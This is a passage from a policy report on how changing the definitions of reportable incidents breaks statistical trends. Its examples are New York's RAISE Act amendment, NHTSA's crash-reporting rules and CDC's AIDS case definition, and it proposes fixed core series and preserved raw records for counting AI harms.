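New York avoided a break in the trend by amending the RAISE Act before anyone had to report under it. The original text covered harm above its thresholds and some events that only showed an increased risk of such harm. Theft of a model's weights could therefore qualify before anyone was hurt, but the California definition that replaced the original text doesn't allow this.

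The new text is therefore narrower for events that have not yet caused harm, though its threshold of more than 50 people is lower than the original 100. When reporting begins in 2027, New York's figures will follow the same definition as California's, but there will be no overlap count because nobody will have filed a report under the original text. Developers could still be asked to keep a private list of events that would have met the original definition, which would show which events the amendment excluded.

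### Stability or relevance

Every change to a definition makes new figures less comparable with old ones, which is a reason to leave it alone. This is partly why NHTSA kept its rule that a system must have been in use within 30 seconds of a crash. But a definition that never changes gradually becomes a worse measure of its subject. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". If CDC had kept its old AIDS list, the trend in cases would have been smoother, but the count would have continued to leave out many people with severe immune damage.

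For AI harms, it is better to keep a small core series fixed and revise the rest at set intervals. Deaths and hospital treatment could form the core for physical harm. For chatbots, the core could be the share of a fixed set of test conversations in which the chatbot confirms a delusion. Editors could then add new kinds of harm in separate categories, as Hubei did, without changing the core.

Raw records make later revisions much easier. Editors at the AI Incident Database are already told to preserve the full text of their sources, so a researcher could apply a new rule to old reports. This works best when the new rule is narrower. A wider rule would require material that editors had rejected under the old one, so databases should keep rejected submissions too. Some recounts will remain impossible because private conversations need the access limits and deletion rules described earlier.

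An organisation may also want a new definition because it would make a problem look smaller. Reuters reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the crash-reporting requirement, a rule Tesla opposed. NHTSA kept the requirement but stopped requiring reports of many Level 2 crashes in which the vehicle had to be towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that the agency should strengthen the programme instead.

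Part of any later fall in Level 2 reports would come from the change in the rules, not from safer cars. The amendment does not show that NHTSA was trying to hide crashes. The agency gave reasons for it, kept the most serious crashes reportable, and estimates that the changes help reduce annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

An agency can make such claims easier to check by publishing a forecast before the new definition takes effect, as CDC did for AIDS. CDC's forecast of a 75% rise was too low, but readers could learn from it that the new definition would cause a large increase. A regulator that narrows a definition could likewise state how many reports it expects to lose and from which kinds of event. If the count then fell much further than forecast, outsiders would have a reason to ask for the records.
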